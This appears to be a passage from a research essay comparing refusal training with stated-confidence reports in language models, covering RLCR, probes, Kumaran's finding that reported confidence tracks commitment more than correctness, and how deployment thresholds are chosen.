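The 7B result is more impressive but comes from a single run. For comparison, Che and colleagues trained a 7B model with a refusal option. It stopped answering questions it usually got right, then began answering them again after more than 6,000 steps, although its average chance of doing so reached only 65%. At that size, the advantage of replacing refusals with confidence reports was therefore faster and more complete coverage.

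### Does stated confidence track correctness?

Che and colleagues measured confidence with a small linear probe of the model's internal state after the question, rather than using confidence the model stated in words. A developer could deploy such a probe, but the experiment doesn't show that the model can learn to state the same confidence in its response. The probe also doesn't take the particular answer into account, so it can't detect a mistake in the reasoning.

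RLCR partly fills this gap because the model writes its confidence in the response. But if a model almost always writes 0, there is rarely a higher number for training to reinforce, much as a model that almost always refuses rarely produces an answer. A probe avoids this problem. Che and colleagues acknowledge it and say it is harmless in practice only because language models start out overconfident.

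A deeper objection is that stated confidence may measure something other than the chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The model was not told about this choice before it rated its confidence.

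Confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The two AUROCs did not differ reliably when the predictor was the probability the model had assigned to its answer.

That gap could appear even if the ratings were honest estimates of correctness. If a model shows only the answers it rates above 0.7, its ratings will predict its choices perfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the answer's probability could explain. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). So the ratings seem to include a willingness to stand by an answer, separate from the evidence for it.

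If a model's confidence still partly reflects commitment to its answer after training, a confidence threshold at deployment would partly select answers the model is inclined to defend. But Kumaran tested ready-made models, not models trained with a reward for accurate confidence. RLCR trains models with a proper scoring rule, which compares each stated confidence with whether the answer was right, and it raised the AUROC for correctness on HotpotQA from 0.50 to 0.69. Repeating Kumaran's test on an RLCR model would show whether training removes the effect of commitment on confidence or only adds better information to it.

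Answer probabilities aren't an easy replacement for stated confidence. In reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer probabilities did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them. One reason is that these models' uncertainty is spread across the reasoning rather than concentrated in the final answer.

Other researchers are trying different ways to measure confidence. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies across samples, so the model never has to state a number. *RL-ARC* (2026) still has the model state its confidence, but in its reasoning as well as its answer.

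### Choosing the threshold

Someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough, and that decision is also a choice of payoffs. A threshold of 0.75, for example, implies the same payoffs as an error penalty of 3. Confidence reports let the developer postpone this choice until they know who is asking and why. A medical service and a quiz app can use the same model with different thresholds, and correcting a bad threshold requires no retraining.

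The threshold works as intended only if stated confidence is accurate near it. RLCR's calibration error on unfamiliar tasks was 0.21. If all of that error were overconfidence, answers reported at 0.85 confidence would be right only 64% of the time. Under Che and colleagues' threshold of 0.818, users would still see those answers, which would lose about 1 point each on average at a penalty of 4.5.

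For models without this training, a threshold on stated confidence isn't always the best way to decide whether to answer. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a prompt that asks for confidence, states the payoffs, adds principles such as humility, and leaves the decision to the model. The threshold was set so that both methods answered the same share of factual questions. Each method's score was the share of wrong answers it withheld minus the share of correct answers it withheld. Averaged over three models, the prompt scored 28.7% higher. With GPT-5 mini, however, the threshold did better, and 32.3% of the answers it showed were wrong, compared with 35.5% for the prompt.

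A threshold also works only if the system can withhold the result. The system can hide a faulty median function after the model has written it, but it can't take back an email an agent has already sent. For such actions, the agent would have to report its confidence before acting.
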